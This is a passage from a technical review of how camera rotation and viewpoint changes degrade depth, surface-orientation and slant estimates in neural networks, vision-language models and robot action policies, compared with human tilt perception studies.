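Better roll estimates would help. *GeoCalib* (2024), a method that estimates camera parameters from one image, has a median roll error of about 0.4 degrees on two sets of photographs, while Tang and colleagues' network has a mean error of 25.9 degrees. These figures are hard to compare because large errors on a minority of pictures can raise the mean much more than the median. A method that is off by 2 degrees on three pictures out of four and by 98 on the fourth has a median error of 2 degrees and a mean of 26. The test pictures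 also differ. Perspective Fields, another published estimator, had a mean error of 18.7 degrees on Tang and colleagues' rotated pictures, much more than in its original evaluation.

Zhu and Zhang (2026) point out in *GravCal* that methods that infer gravity from a picture often depend on upright training images themselves, and get worse on sideways and nearly inverted pictures. Motion sensors don't depend on the picture, but when the device moves, their readings mix gravity with other acceleration. In 148,000 frames that Zhu and Zhang recorded with phones and tablets, often while deliberately turning them, a standard filter on the sensor data missed the direction of gravity by 22.0 degrees on average. Their network uses the picture to correct the sensor's estimate, which reduced the average error to 14.2 degrees.

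*Surface Normal Estimation of Tilted Images via Spatial Rectifier* (Do, Vuong and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to choose a rotation that makes the surface orientations in a picture resemble those in the training set, while keeping as much of the picture as possible in view. The rotated picture need not be perfectly upright. A second network estimates the orientations in the warped picture, and the system then rotates them back. This method outperformed training on rotated pictures and can correct pitch as well as roll.

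### Giving the network the camera's pose

A developer can supply the camera's orientation as an input instead of changing the picture. *Camera Pose Matters* (Zhao, Kong and Fowlkes, 2020) compares this approach with several ways of changing the training set. The models were trained on 10,000 images with the usual mix of camera poses, then tested on one set with the same mix and another spread evenly over pitch, roll and height. The study used InteriorNet, which consists of rendered rooms with hardly any roll, and ScanNet, which has real recordings with substantial roll.

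| AbsRel | InteriorNet, usual poses | InteriorNet, even spread | ScanNet, usual poses | ScanNet, even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.154 | 0.183 | 0.125 | 0.177 |
| Repeating rare poses | 0.192 | 0.210 | 0.216 | 0.218 |
| Re-rendered views | 0.138 | 0.168 | 0.115 | 0.166 |
| Camera pose as input | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.108 | 0.154 |
| Re-rendered views and pose | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.102 | 0.143 |

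Repeating the images with rare poses made the results worse, even on test sets with evenly spread poses. Repetition adds no new views and makes the network fit a few images too closely at the expense of the rest. To add new views, Zhao and colleagues re-rendered images with the camera virtually rotated by up to 6 degrees about each axis, moving every pixel to its new position and recalculating its depth. Results improved with larger rotations up to about 40 degrees, but at 80 degrees too much of the new frame was empty.

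To supply the pose, they gave the network a fourth image channel next to red, green and blue. It contains the depth at which each pixel's line of sight would hit the floor or ceiling of an empty room 3 m high. For the floor, this is the ground-plane rule calculated in advance. If a camera at height h has no pitch and a roll of ω that brings the ground towards the left side of the picture, the floor depth at pixel (x, y) is

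Z = f · h / (y · cos ω − x · sin ω)

With f = 1000 pixels, h = 1.5 m and a roll of 30 degrees, three pixels that all lie 150 pixels below the centre of the image have different floor depths: 6.5 m at 200 pixels to the left, 11.5 m in the middle and 50 m at 200 pixels to the right. Without roll, all three depths would be 10 m. Supplying roll, pitch and height as three constant channels worked less well, since a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere and has difficulty relating a constant to a position in the image.

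The pose channel helps only if camera poses vary in training. When Zhao and colleagues trained only on nearly level InteriorNet images from about 1.5 m above the floor and tested on the usual mix, the pose channel changed the error only from 0.265 to 0.264. Re-rendered views lowered it to 0.237, and combining them with the pose channel lowered it to 0.216. The bird's-eye-view network had the same problem, ignoring camera parameters that never varied in its training.

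The pose must also be roughly right. On InteriorNet, the pose channel improved results as long as the error was under 5 degrees in pitch and under 0.3 m in height. A motion sensor that misses the direction of gravity by 22 degrees would be well outside that range. Even correct camera data can worsen results when a network has learned to use it only under narrow conditions. When Chen and colleagues gave one version of Depth Anything 3 the true cameras for its multi-view reconstructions, its average score fell from 0.667 to 0.222.

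### Tasks whose answers don't change with rotation

Tang and colleagues' own remedy, ID-Constraint, gives the network extra tasks during training whose correct answers stay the same when the image is rotated. This is meant to make the network base its depth estimates more on evidence that survives rotation. The extra output layers for these tasks are removed after training, so they don't slow down the finished network.

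Four of the tasks come from Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024), in *DepthCues*, who tested whether image networks contain the cues that people use to see depth. They trained small probes on the features of 20 networks for six tasks:

- finding the horizon
- finding the point where parallel lines converge
- matching a shadow to its object
- judging whether something hides part of an object
- judging which of two objects is larger in reality
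- judging from the density of a texture which of two regions is closer

Depth Anything V2 had the best average score across the six tasks and CLIP the worst. Networks that did well on these tasks also tended to estimate depth well. This correlation doesn't show that using the cues makes the estimates accurate, and training on the cues directly helped only a little. When Danier and colleagues trained DINOv2 on all six tasks, the share of pixels with an estimated depth within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth fell from 87.8% to 87.1% with the new features alone, but rose to 88.5% with the new and original features combined.

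Tang and colleagues left out the tasks about the horizon and converging lines because their answers rotate with the image. They added two tasks that require an answer for every pixel and describe local shape without reference to up or down. The first task is to estimate how much a pixel's depth differs from the average of the 5 × 5 pixels around it. The second is to estimate how steeply depth changes at that pixel, ignoring the sign and averaging over four directions.

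Most of the improvement in the table comes from the other two remedies, which ID-Constraint includes.

| Remedies, 0–90° | AbsRel |
|---|---|
| None | 0.135 |
| Random rotation | 0.119 |
| Random rotation and auxiliary tasks | 0.114 |
| Levelling | 0.112 |
| Random rotation and levelling | 0.110 |
| All three | 0.106 |

The auxiliary tasks lower the error by 0.005 without levelling and by 0.004 with it. The second difference is statistically reliable, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.005. Its cause is less clear, because the version with auxiliary tasks also trained on additional pictures (about 108,000 samples per pass, counting repeats) and learned depth from them. Training on the same additional pictures without the auxiliary tasks would show whether the tasks themselves lower the error.

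## Errors in surface slant and tilt

When a camera rolls, every point keeps its depth, but the tilt of every surface relative to the camera shifts by the angle of the roll. A network that has learned which tilts are usual in level photographs may therefore misjudge surface tilt in a rolled one, even where its depth estimates are roughly right. People have learned such regularities too, and researchers have measured the resulting errors more thoroughly in people than in networks.

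### Which tilts are common

In *Estimating 3D tilt from local image cues in natural scenes*, Burge, McCann and Geisler (2016) collected 90 stereo pairs of photographs to find out which surface orientations are common. Laser measurements of distance at every pixel gave them about 600 million samples of surface tilt. The tilts of the ground (90 degrees) and of tree trunks (0 or 180 degrees) were far more frequent than the oblique tilts between them.

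Using the same photographs, Kim and Burge (2020) found in *Natural scene statistics predict how humans pool information across space* that neighbouring tilts also tend to be similar. The region of similar tilt around a point on a tree trunk is tall and narrow, while around a point on the ground it is wide and covers a larger area. Slant has a simpler regularity, which follows from projection. The more steeply a surface is slanted, the less of the picture it covers, so a patch slanted at 75 degrees fills only about a quarter of the area it would fill if seen head-on.

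These statistics apply to pictures taken at eye height with a level gaze. Rolling the camera by 45 degrees would move the peaks to 45 and 135 degrees, where level pictures have few surfaces.

### Predicting human errors from scenes alone

In Kim and Burge's 2018 experiment, people viewed small patches of these scenes with both eyes through a virtual opening 1 or 3 degrees wide. They turned a marker to show the tilt at the centre. The 3,600 natural patches were divided equally among the tilts, so oblique tilts were much more common than in ordinary scenes. For comparison, the same people judged flat artificial surfaces covered with stripes or noise, which matched the natural patches in tilt, slant, distance and contrast.

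People's answers for the artificial surfaces were correct on average at every tilt, but their answers for the natural patches clustered around horizontal and vertical tilts. When the true tilt was 60 degrees, people often answered 0 or 90, so the most common errors were −60 and +30 degrees.

Kim and Burge predicted these errors with a table built entirely from the scenes. For every pixel in the photographs, they calculated three cues:

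- the direction in which brightness changes fastest
- the main direction of the texture
- the direction in which disparity, here the difference between the two eyes' views, changes fastest

They divided each of the three cues into 64 steps, which gives 262,144 combinations. For each combination, they averaged the true tilts of all the pixels that had it. The average has to be circular because, if tilts 180 degrees apart count as the same, tilts of 170 and 10 degrees differ by only 20 degrees. To predict the tilt of a patch, they calculated its three cues and looked up the average for that combination.

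Each entry in the table is the mean of the tilts consistent with the cues, as in the Bayesian formula for depth. These averages already include the prior because common tilts contribute more pixels to them. No entry was fitted to human answers, so the model could have failed to match people, whereas a model with adjustable parameters can be tuned to match them.

The table predicted how often people gave each answer, their average error at each tilt and how much their answers varied. It also reproduced the two peaks in the errors at 60 degrees. The peaks arise because some oblique patches have cues that usually accompany the ground, and others have cues that usually accompany upright surfaces.

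Kim and Burge also ran a harder test, of whether the table predicts which individual patches people get wrong. Errors could correlate merely because people and the table have the same average error at each tilt, so Kim and Burge subtracted each observer's average error, and the table's, at every true tilt. The remaining errors still correlated, in some cases nearly as strongly as two people's errors correlate with each other. Removing the tested patches from the 600 million samples made no difference, and the other models they tried predicted human answers less well.

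The study had only three observers, and two of them were Kim and Burge. The third did not know the study's purpose, and all three showed the same pattern. The table predicted less variation on the artificial surfaces than people showed, perhaps because it contains no noise from the visual system.

People often misjudged oblique tilts, but their oblique answers were about as reliable as their other answers. Suppose half of the surfaces with a tilt of 60 degrees have clear cues, and the other half look like ground. Observers will judge the clear ones correctly and place the rest near 90 degrees, missing half of the 60-degree surfaces. But an answer of 60 will nearly always be right, because only clear cues can overcome the prior toward 90 degrees.

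The quality of the cues also depends on the surface. The average error was about 20 degrees lower at a slant of 60 degrees than at 30 degrees, and it increased by about 15 degrees over a tenfold increase in distance. It was about 25 degrees higher on the most uneven surfaces than on flat ones. Burge and colleagues had already found that the best possible estimates from these cues were more accurate above 40 degrees of slant but still strongly biased towards horizontal and vertical tilts.

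Showing people the whole scene instead of a small patch barely helped in the 2018 experiment, which suggests that the useful evidence lies close to the point in question. In the 2020 study, Kim and Burge combined the table's estimates over a neighbourhood whose shape depended on the tilt at its centre. This made the estimates more accurate and closer to human answers. The neighbourhood size that gave the most accurate estimates was about the same as the size that best predicted human answers.

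A network trained on these scenes with squared error and the same three cues should approach the same table. A network given a single image would lack disparity, the only one of the three cues that reliably distinguishes a surface receding upwards from one receding downwards. It could use other cues, but where they were weak, its estimates would depend more on the prior.

### Horizontal and vertical edges in trained networks

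The texture cue depends on the orientation of edges in the image, and horizontal and vertical edges are more common in photographs than diagonal ones. Benjamin, Qiu and colleagues (2019, *Shared visual illusions between humans and artificial neural networks*) tested whether classifiers reflect this imbalance. They showed trained networks striped patterns and measured how much the activity of the networks' units changed when the stripes rotated slightly.

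A standard measure of this sensitivity is Fisher information. For a single unit, it is

J(θ) = (change in average activity per degree)² / variance of the activity

and the values for independent units add up. If a unit's activity changes by 0.05 per degree and has a variance of 0.01, J is 0.25. The standard deviation of an unbiased estimate of orientation is then at least 1 / √J, or 2 degrees.

In the early layers of AlexNet, J was highest near horizontal and vertical and roughly proportional to the square of how common each orientation is. Theories of efficient coding predict this relation for a system that allocates limited resources where they are needed most often. If horizontal edges are three times as common as diagonal ones, their J should be nine times as high and their smallest detectable rotation a third as large. *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural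 coding resources*, which concerns the tilt of lines rather than surfaces, reports a similar match in people's judgments and in the activity of their early visual cortex.

A correlation with photographs does not prove that the photographs cause the bias, since the square pixel grid on which networks process images could also cause it. In *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set statistics*, Henderson and Serences (2021) therefore trained the classifier VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs that were either upright or rotated by 22.5 or 45 degrees. They trained four networks on each version. A soft-edged round mask hid the borders of the rotated pictures, which would have added edges of their own.

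The orientations to which the networks were most sensitive depended on how their training images were rotated. Networks trained on images rotated by 45 degrees were most sensitive near the diagonals, and those trained on images rotated by 22.5 degrees were most sensitive between the diagonals and the horizontal and vertical. Untrained networks had almost no bias, apart from a weak one toward horizontal and vertical in the last layers. In trained networks the bias appeared early, after 50,000 of 400,000 training steps, so it may help a network to recognise objects.

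The results matched the theory only partly, because sensitivity was highest about 5 degrees to either side of the most common orientations and dipped at those orientations. Many units responded most strongly to exactly horizontal or vertical edges. A response curve is flat at its peak, so a small rotation from there barely changes a unit's activity. These units are therefore good at detecting common edges but poor at measuring their exact angles.

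Henderson and Serences found little bias in the first four to six layers, whereas Benjamin and colleagues found it early in AlexNet. The test images probably explain the difference. Henderson and Serences used filtered photographs dominated by coarse patterns, and when they switched to fine stripes, many first-layer units preferred horizontal or vertical orientations. Benjamin and colleagues had also found that, with coarse stripes, the bias appeared only in later layers.

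The training images are not the only cause. In later work, Benjamin and colleagues (2022) found that networks kept some of their old preference after training on rotated pictures. They also found the same overall pattern of sensitivity in VGG16, ResNet18 and transformers, and it disappeared when they shuffled the trained weights. The evidence that training images shape sensitivity to edges is therefore strong, but none of these experiments tested whether that sensitivity causes errors in estimates of surface tilt.

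### Why a prior can also push estimates away

In 2019, Benjamin and colleagues added a small output layer to AlexNet and trained it to report the orientation of noisy textures. Its estimates shifted away from the nearest horizontal or vertical, and shifted more when the textures were noisier. People can make the same error. One might instead expect a network trained on many horizontal edges to judge other edges as more horizontal than they are.

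This happens because the prior affects how precisely orientation is measured as well as how the measurement is interpreted. For example, a scale for orientation might have marks at 0, 2, 5, 9, 14 and 20 degrees from horizontal. Each mark stands for an equal share of the training edges, so the marks are closer together near horizontal, where edges are common.

Suppose the scale reads 9 degrees, but noise may have moved the reading by up to two marks in either direction, with every shift equally likely. The edge could then be at 2, 5, 9, 14 or 20 degrees. These angles are equally probable because the marks are already spaced to account for how common each angle is. Their mean is 10 degrees, so the best estimate is farther from horizontal than the reading. If noise moves the reading by at most one mark, the possible angles are 5, 9 and 14 degrees, and their mean is 9.3.

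If the marks were evenly spaced, at 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 degrees, the candidates nearer to horizontal would be more probable and the mean would fall below 9 degrees. The same prior can therefore bias an estimate toward or away from common values, depending on whether the measurement is more precise for those values.

Benjamin and colleagues found that VGG16 was more sensitive to changes in small angles between two lines, which are more common in natural scenes, than to changes in large ones. When they trained an output layer to estimate the local orientation of lines, its errors were in the same directions as those people report in two classic illusions. In the Zöllner illusion, short slanting strokes make parallel lines seem to converge. In the Hering illusion, a fan of lines makes straight lines seem to bend.

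In natural scenes, by contrast, people's estimates of surface tilt move towards the common values. This is probably because most of the uncertainty comes from the scene. Many different surfaces produce the same cues, and measuring the cues more precisely would not distinguish them. Kim and Burge suggest that this variation may be much larger than the noise inside the visual system. The source of the uncertainty can't explain every case, however, because the noise in the 2019 experiment was also in the image. An output layer trained equally on all orientations should not favour horizontal, so the bias also depends on the layer's training images.

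### Slant from texture

Researchers have studied slant mostly with artificial surfaces that offer a single cue. When a surface covered with equal round dots slants away from the viewer, each dot looks like an ellipse, and dots farther away look smaller. For a camera with focal length f, the image of a dot of diameter D at distance d is about f · D / d wide. Its length in the direction of tilt is that width multiplied by the cosine of the slant. A dot that looks half as long as it is wide therefore lies on a surface turned 60 degrees from facing the viewer.

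The standard test shows two slanted surfaces that meet in a vertical fold, like the covers of an open book. The fold may point towards the viewer (a ridge) or away (a valley). *Anchored, Not Graded* (Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment on people by Todd and colleagues (2005). For regular dot patterns, the gain was about 0.56, so people would judge a 60-degree slant as about 34 degrees. They judged the sides of ridges to be steeper than equally slanted sides of valleys, and reported more slant when the picture covered a wider field of view. They told ridges from valleys correctly about 86% of the time overall, but did no better than chance when the field was 5 degrees wide.

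Narrow views are hard because dot size changes little across them. The ellipses are alike on a ridge and a valley, so only the change in dot size distinguishes the two shapes. If the dots in the middle of each side indicate a slant of 60 degrees, the far edge of each side is just 8% more distant than the near edge when the field is 5 degrees wide, but 2.7 times as distant when it is 60 degrees wide.

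Much of the difference between ridges and valleys may have a geometric cause too. Optical slant is the angle between the line of sight and the surface normal (the direction perpendicular to the surface). It equals the slant only at the centre of the picture. In these displays, if V is the width of the field of view and the optical slant is that at the middle of each side, then

slant of a ridge = optical slant − V / 4

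slant of a valley = optical slant + V / 4

In a 60-degree field of view, the sides of a ridge with a slant of 45 degrees have an optical slant of 60 degrees, while those of a valley with the same slant have an optical slant of 30 degrees. Someone who judged slant from the shape of the dots alone would see the ridge as much steeper than the valley. This bias can arise without a prior about which surfaces are common.

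### Networks that copy images and networks that measure slant

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether networks acquire human-like biases in perceiving slant in *On Human-like Biases in Convolutional Neural Networks for the Perception of Slant* (2023). They rendered 2,000 pictures of folded, dotted surfaces, combining ten optical slants from 25 to 60 degrees, ten fields of view from 5 to 60 degrees, two kinds of fold and ten dot patterns. They trained one group of networks only to reproduce the pictures after compressing them into 64 numbers, and another group to output the true slant.

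A network that copies pictures doesn't output a slant estimate, so Wang and colleagues derived one from the list of 64 numbers that represented each picture. They fitted the boundary that best separated the lists for ridges from those for valleys. They used the side a picture fell on as the network's classification of the fold, and its distance from the boundary as a proxy for perceived slant.

By these measures, the copying networks had biases like people's. The main design distinguished ridges from valleys 96.4% of the time and made errors only when the field of view was 25 degrees or less. The measure used in place of slant increased with the field of view and was larger for ridges than for valleys. Three other designs showed the same trends, with accuracies of 84.0% to 98.0%. Three of the four designs also gave higher values for regular dot patterns than for irregular ones, as people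 do. The networks trained on true slant had no measurable average error and showed no difference between ridges and valleys.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the training goal determines whether human-like biases appear, but they tested the two groups of networks differently. They used answers in degrees for the networks trained with slant labels, and a distance with no unit for the copying networks. This distance can't show whether a network underestimates slant, so the copying networks have no gain to compare with the human value of 0.56. When Wang and colleagues applied the distance measure to the networks trained with labels, it also rose with the field of view before levelling off. The measure itself may therefore produce part of the human-like pattern.

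Optical slant also helps explain the copying networks' bias towards ridges. Their distance measure rose closely with optical slant, which is higher for a ridge than for a valley of the same true slant. None of these networks had ever received a photograph, and ridges and valleys were equally frequent in training. The experiment is therefore evidence that a network can acquire human-like biases from image geometry and the training task, without a prior learned from natural scenes.

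### Answers that cluster at a few angles

Zhang and colleagues tested six families of open VLMs on the same kind of picture. They used 2,000 pictures for training and 400 for testing, and asked for an angle between −90 and +90 degrees, negative for valleys and positive for ridges. They tried several prompts, some of which included an explanation of how slant distorts the dots.

The models' answers barely depended on the picture. They clustered at a few values, most often 0 and ±45 degrees, and in many conditions a single number made up more than half of the answers. Neither repeating the question nor showing four labelled examples helped. One model, Moondream, copied −23 from the sample answer in the question. A person with a gain of 0.56, by contrast, still gives a larger answer for a steeper surface.

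Zhang and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on the labelled pictures.

| Passes through the training pictures | 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 48.3° | 18.9° | 5.6° | 4.7° |
| Different answers to 400 pictures | 3 | 38 | 70 | 171 |
| Pictures given the commonest answer | 208 | 114 | 30 | 10 |

The original error of 48.3 degrees was larger than the error from always answering 0, which would have been about 42.5 degrees, the average slant in the set. Mistaking a ridge for a valley produces a large error, since an answer of −45 for a surface at +45 is off by 90 degrees. Training raised the accuracy for ridges and valleys from 50% to 96.8%.

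Zhang and colleagues stress that some clustering remained after training, but it was minor compared with the original failure. The model gave 171 different answers, none more than ten times, and even perfect answers would have taken no more than 200 values because the pictures contained only 200 different slants. The model had been trained on the same kind of dotted fold used in the test, so the result doesn't show that it could estimate the slant of a roof in a photograph.

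Another 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also gave clustered answers. The strongest models of late 2026 were not tested. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered −45 for 301 of the 400 pictures, and Qwen3.6-35B answered 0 for 274. The GPT models' answers varied more but were still inaccurate. The true slant explained at most 16% of the variation in any model's answers. Accuracy for ridges and valleys was between 46% and 58%, where guessing gives 50%.

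### A wrong estimate or a wrong report

A wrong tilt report can come from a wrong estimate or from an error in reporting the estimate. In Kim and Burge's experiments with people, for example, an observer might have seen a tilt of 60 degrees correctly but set the marker to 90. They argued that this was unlikely because the same people used the same marker without bias on artificial surfaces. If people used the marker the same way on natural patches, their errors there must have come from their estimates.

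Researchers can look for a slant estimate directly in a network's internal activations. Zhang and colleagues took the activations that the image part of a VLM passes to its language part, averaged them over each picture, and trained a linear probe to predict slant from the result. They trained the probe on the 2,000 training pictures and tested it on the other 400, using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average slant.

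| Input to the language part | R² for slant | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.828 | 14.5° |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.890 | 10.2° |
| PaliGemma-3B | 0.893 | 10.5° |

The probes' answers took between 333 and 354 different values and varied smoothly with the true slant. The models therefore contained information about slant that a weighted sum could extract. The trained version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an average error of only 4.7 degrees, so its image encoder must pass on even more information than this simple probe recovers.

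In probes at different depths of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, R² for optical slant rose from 0.03 before the first full layer to 0.99 after it, as expected for a property that the shape of the dots reveals. R² for slant relative to the camera rose from 0.33 to 0.88 about halfway through the image part of the model. This later rise fits the formulas for ridges and valleys, which also require the kind of fold and the field of view. The score then fell to 0.77 in the last layer and rose to 0.83 after a step that merges neighbouring patches.

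Chameleon, which processes images and text in the same layers, lost slant information later. Its R² for slant stayed above 0.9 through most of its layers but fell to 0.065 in the last one, just before the model outputs text.

Zhang and colleagues infer that the models have a readout problem, meaning that they encode the geometry but don't use it in their answers. The VLMs that based their answers on height in the picture, despite containing usable information about depth, had a similar problem. No single component seems to be responsible. Zhang and colleagues worked with two models and disabled their attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the text and image, one at a time. At most, this shifted the models' answers from one number they often gave to another.

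One suggested cause is how VLMs learn to write numbers. A network that outputs a depth in metres receives a smaller penalty for a small error than for a large one. A language model learns to predict the exact next piece of text, so if the correct piece is "42", the loss does not treat "41" as closer than "90". When the model is uncertain and gives its most probable answer, that answer will be the most common number instead of an average. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that models may give default values when a picture lacks the shading, outlines and familiar objects of ordinary photographs.

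Difficulty with numbers can't be the whole explanation, because the models also failed when Zhang and colleagues asked only for one word, "ridge" or "valley", to describe the fold. Accuracy stayed near 50%, and about 90% of the answers were the same word. At least part of the problem must therefore be in connecting the visual information to the meaning of the question. A probe can't test whether the models make that connection, because the probe is trained to make it from 2,000 labelled examples.

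The tendency to answer 45 degrees could also reflect a prior about shapes. When two surfaces meet at a right angle and face the camera symmetrically, each has a slant of 45 degrees, and right angles are common in buildings, boxes and furniture. Asking for the angle between the two surfaces could distinguish between the explanations. A model with a prior for right angles should answer 90, while one biased towards the number 45 should still answer 45.

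### When the camera rolls or pitches

Networks that estimate surface orientation output the surface normal at each pixel as three numbers (n_x, n_y, n_z) relative to the camera. If n_z is the component pointing towards the camera, the slant is the angle whose cosine is n_z, and the tilt is the direction of (n_x, n_y) in the image.

Camera roll is harder for a network that predicts surface normals than for one that predicts depth, because a correct normal map has to rotate with the image and so does the vector at each pixel. A developer who trains on rotated images has to rotate the vectors in the labels too, or the network will learn that floors in rolled images still face the top of the frame.

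If a network always assumed a level camera, the size of its errors would depend on the surface. The table gives the angle between the true and predicted normals after the camera turns 30 degrees, for a room whose far wall originally faced the camera squarely.

| | Roll of 30° | Pitch of 30° | Turn of 30° to the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 30° | 30° | 0° |
| Far wall | 0° | 30° | 30° |
| Side wall | 30° | 0° | 30° |

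A rotation leaves unchanged any normal that lies along its axis, which is why each kind of camera movement spares one surface. For surfaces in between, the error under roll depends on the slant σ. If the predicted tilt is wrong by an angle δ and the slant is right, the error e in the normal follows from

cos e = cos² σ + sin² σ · cos δ

When δ is 30 degrees, the error is 29.5 degrees for a surface slanted at 80 degrees but only 10 degrees for a surface slanted at 20 degrees. Averaging the error over all pixels can therefore hide the effect of roll if most of the image shows surfaces that nearly face the camera.

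The method of Do and colleagues warps each picture towards the orientations common in the training set, then rotates the network's estimates back. The rotation is known exactly, so undoing it adds no error, even if it was poorly chosen. A poor choice only leaves the network with a less familiar picture.

The table also suggests a way to test whether current networks rely on a gravity prior. If a network defaults to the orientations common in level photographs, roll should cause large errors on floors and side walls but almost none on a wall that faces the camera. If the errors come instead from lost resolution or empty corners, the facing wall should also show large errors. Sorting the errors on rolled pictures by the true orientation of each surface would distinguish the two causes without training a new network.

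## Robots whose camera has been moved

Many robot policies turn camera images directly into movements without outputting a depth or surface orientation, so a misjudged distance shows up only as a failed grasp. Because most of these policies learn from a fixed camera, they can fail when someone bumps or remounts it.

### From images to movements

In a vision-language-action model (VLA), an image encoder converts patches of each picture into features, a language model combines these with the words of the instruction, and a final part outputs the next few movements. A movement typically consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its orientation and one for opening or closing it. OpenVLA, an early open model, divides the range of each number into 256 intervals and predicts an interval the way a language model predicts a word. π0 and its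 successor π0.5 start from random numbers and gradually adjust them until they form a sequence of movements.

These numbers usually describe movement relative to the robot's base, while the images show the scene relative to the camera. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, blame this mismatch for much of the trouble. If Δp_c is a movement relative to the camera, the same movement relative to the base is

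Δp_b = R · Δp_c

where R is the rotation between camera and base. With a fixed camera R never changes, so training can build it into the network's weights. A given position in the image then always calls for the same reach, and the network never has to work out where the camera is.

Suppose a camera with a focal length of 1000 pixels is 1 m from the centre of a table, where the gripper is. A cup stands 30 cm beyond the gripper along the viewing axis, so it appears in the middle column of the image. If the camera moves 15 degrees to the right around the table and still points at the centre, the cup appears 60 pixels to the right of the middle. A policy that still used the first camera position would send the gripper 29 cm forwards and 7.8 cm to the right, and miss the cup by about 8 cm.

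A robot that takes new pictures as it moves could recover from a 15-degree error in direction. If it measured the remaining gap to its target in each picture and moved that distance 15 degrees off course each time, a 30 cm gap would shrink to 7.8 cm, then 2.0 cm, then 0.5 cm. But in simulated tests by Li, Jiang and colleagues, the success rate of a π0 policy trained from one viewpoint fell from 65.3% to 6.3% when the camera was turned 15 degrees. The error in direction alone doesn't easily explain so large a drop. The policy may have learned to reach for a fixed place for each position in the image, or the new view may disrupt its visual features altogether.

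### Seven kinds of change

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten VLAs on altered versions of LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. They changed the layout of the objects, the scene camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures or the image quality. To change the viewpoint, they moved the camera to between 1.01 and 2 times its original distance, moved it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turned it on the spot by 2 to 10 degrees.

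| Success rate | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 4.4% | 25.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 68.2% | 92.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all tasks | 97.6% | 57.9% | 30.6% | 91.6% | 83.6% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 58.3% | 36.7% | 87.9% | 90.4% |
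| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 73.0% | 67.7% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 59.1% | 80.0% |
| Nora | 87.9% | 4.0% | 41.1% | 31.0% | 50.5% |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 0.3% | 30.2% | 29.4% | 14.5% |

Fei and colleagues describe this as a drop from 95% to below 30% under modest changes. Those figures fit π0, UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera, but moving the camera 75 degrees around the table is more than a modest change.

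Small camera movements also sharply reduce success rates. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the camera tests on a π0.5 model trained with a fixed scene camera and no wrist view. It succeeded in 91.1% of runs with the camera in its original position and in 45.7% when the camera was turned 2 to 10 degrees in place. Success fell to 13.2% when the camera was moved around the scene and to 1.1% when its distance from the scene was changed.

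The last figure is evidence about the cause. Moving a camera straight back leaves R unchanged, so a policy that had only memorised R would still move in the right direction. The move does change the size of everything in the picture and its distance from the centre.

Other tests by Fei and colleagues also suggest that the models memorised positions. Several models handled extra objects on the table well but failed much more often when the target was in a new position. When the instruction named a different object, models usually reached for the original one, for example picking up the soup when asked for butter.

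### The wrist camera

Many robots have a second camera on the wrist. LIBERO-Plus moves the scene camera but not the wrist camera, so a policy can score well by ignoring the scene view. OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7% with its wrist view and 16.8% without it. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the scene image, three models with a wrist view still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs.

The wrist camera is a weakness if its mounting changes. In *AnyCamVLA*, Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) observed that a 3 cm shift could halve the success rate. On LIBERO's longest tasks, their π0.5 averaged 49.0% success after changes to the scene camera and 28.6% after changes to the wrist camera.

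A wrist view also changes how robots fail. In *CoRe-VLA*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) moved a real robot's scene camera by up to 1.6 m and sorted the failures of π0.5. At the largest shift, 77% of all trials ended with a competent movement that was wrong for the task, such as grasping a tape measure before opening the lid of the basket meant to hold it. Only 10% ended without any useful step. They infer that the wrist view still guides the hand while the policy loses track of the overall scene.

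### Are the image features at fault?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, argue that the part of a VLA that plans movements stays intact and merely receives distorted features. To test this, they froze π0.5 and trained only a correction to its image features F:

F′ = (1 + γ) · F + β

Here γ and β each contain one number for each of the 2,048 features, and the same correction applies to every patch. Training used one demonstration per task from the new viewpoint. Learning these 4,096 numbers raised success from 48.5% to 87.1%. Making small adjustments inside the image encoder, using 4.7 million parameters, raised it to 90.8%, about the same as the 90.3% reached by adapting the whole model with 467 million.

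The result shows that a very small change can be enough, but it is weaker evidence about where the fault lies, because Li, Zhang and colleagues did not try adapting only the planning part. Their policy also had an unmoved wrist camera, and a correction with γ close to −1 would erase the scene image, so some of the gain could come from relying more on the wrist camera. Repeating the test without the wrist camera would settle this.

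Evidence from the other groups is mixed. Huang and colleagues gave π0.5 additional features that stay stable across viewpoints, derived from the reconstruction network VGGT, but it scored only 15.3% on moved cameras. The policy appeared not to use the new features. But Li, Jiang and colleagues found that policies given the exact camera pose still got worse as the training viewpoints became sparser, so an unfamiliar view causes errors even when the camera geometry is known. The comparison of image networks in the section on recognition also showed that features change as a camera moves around an object.

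### Giving the policy its old view back

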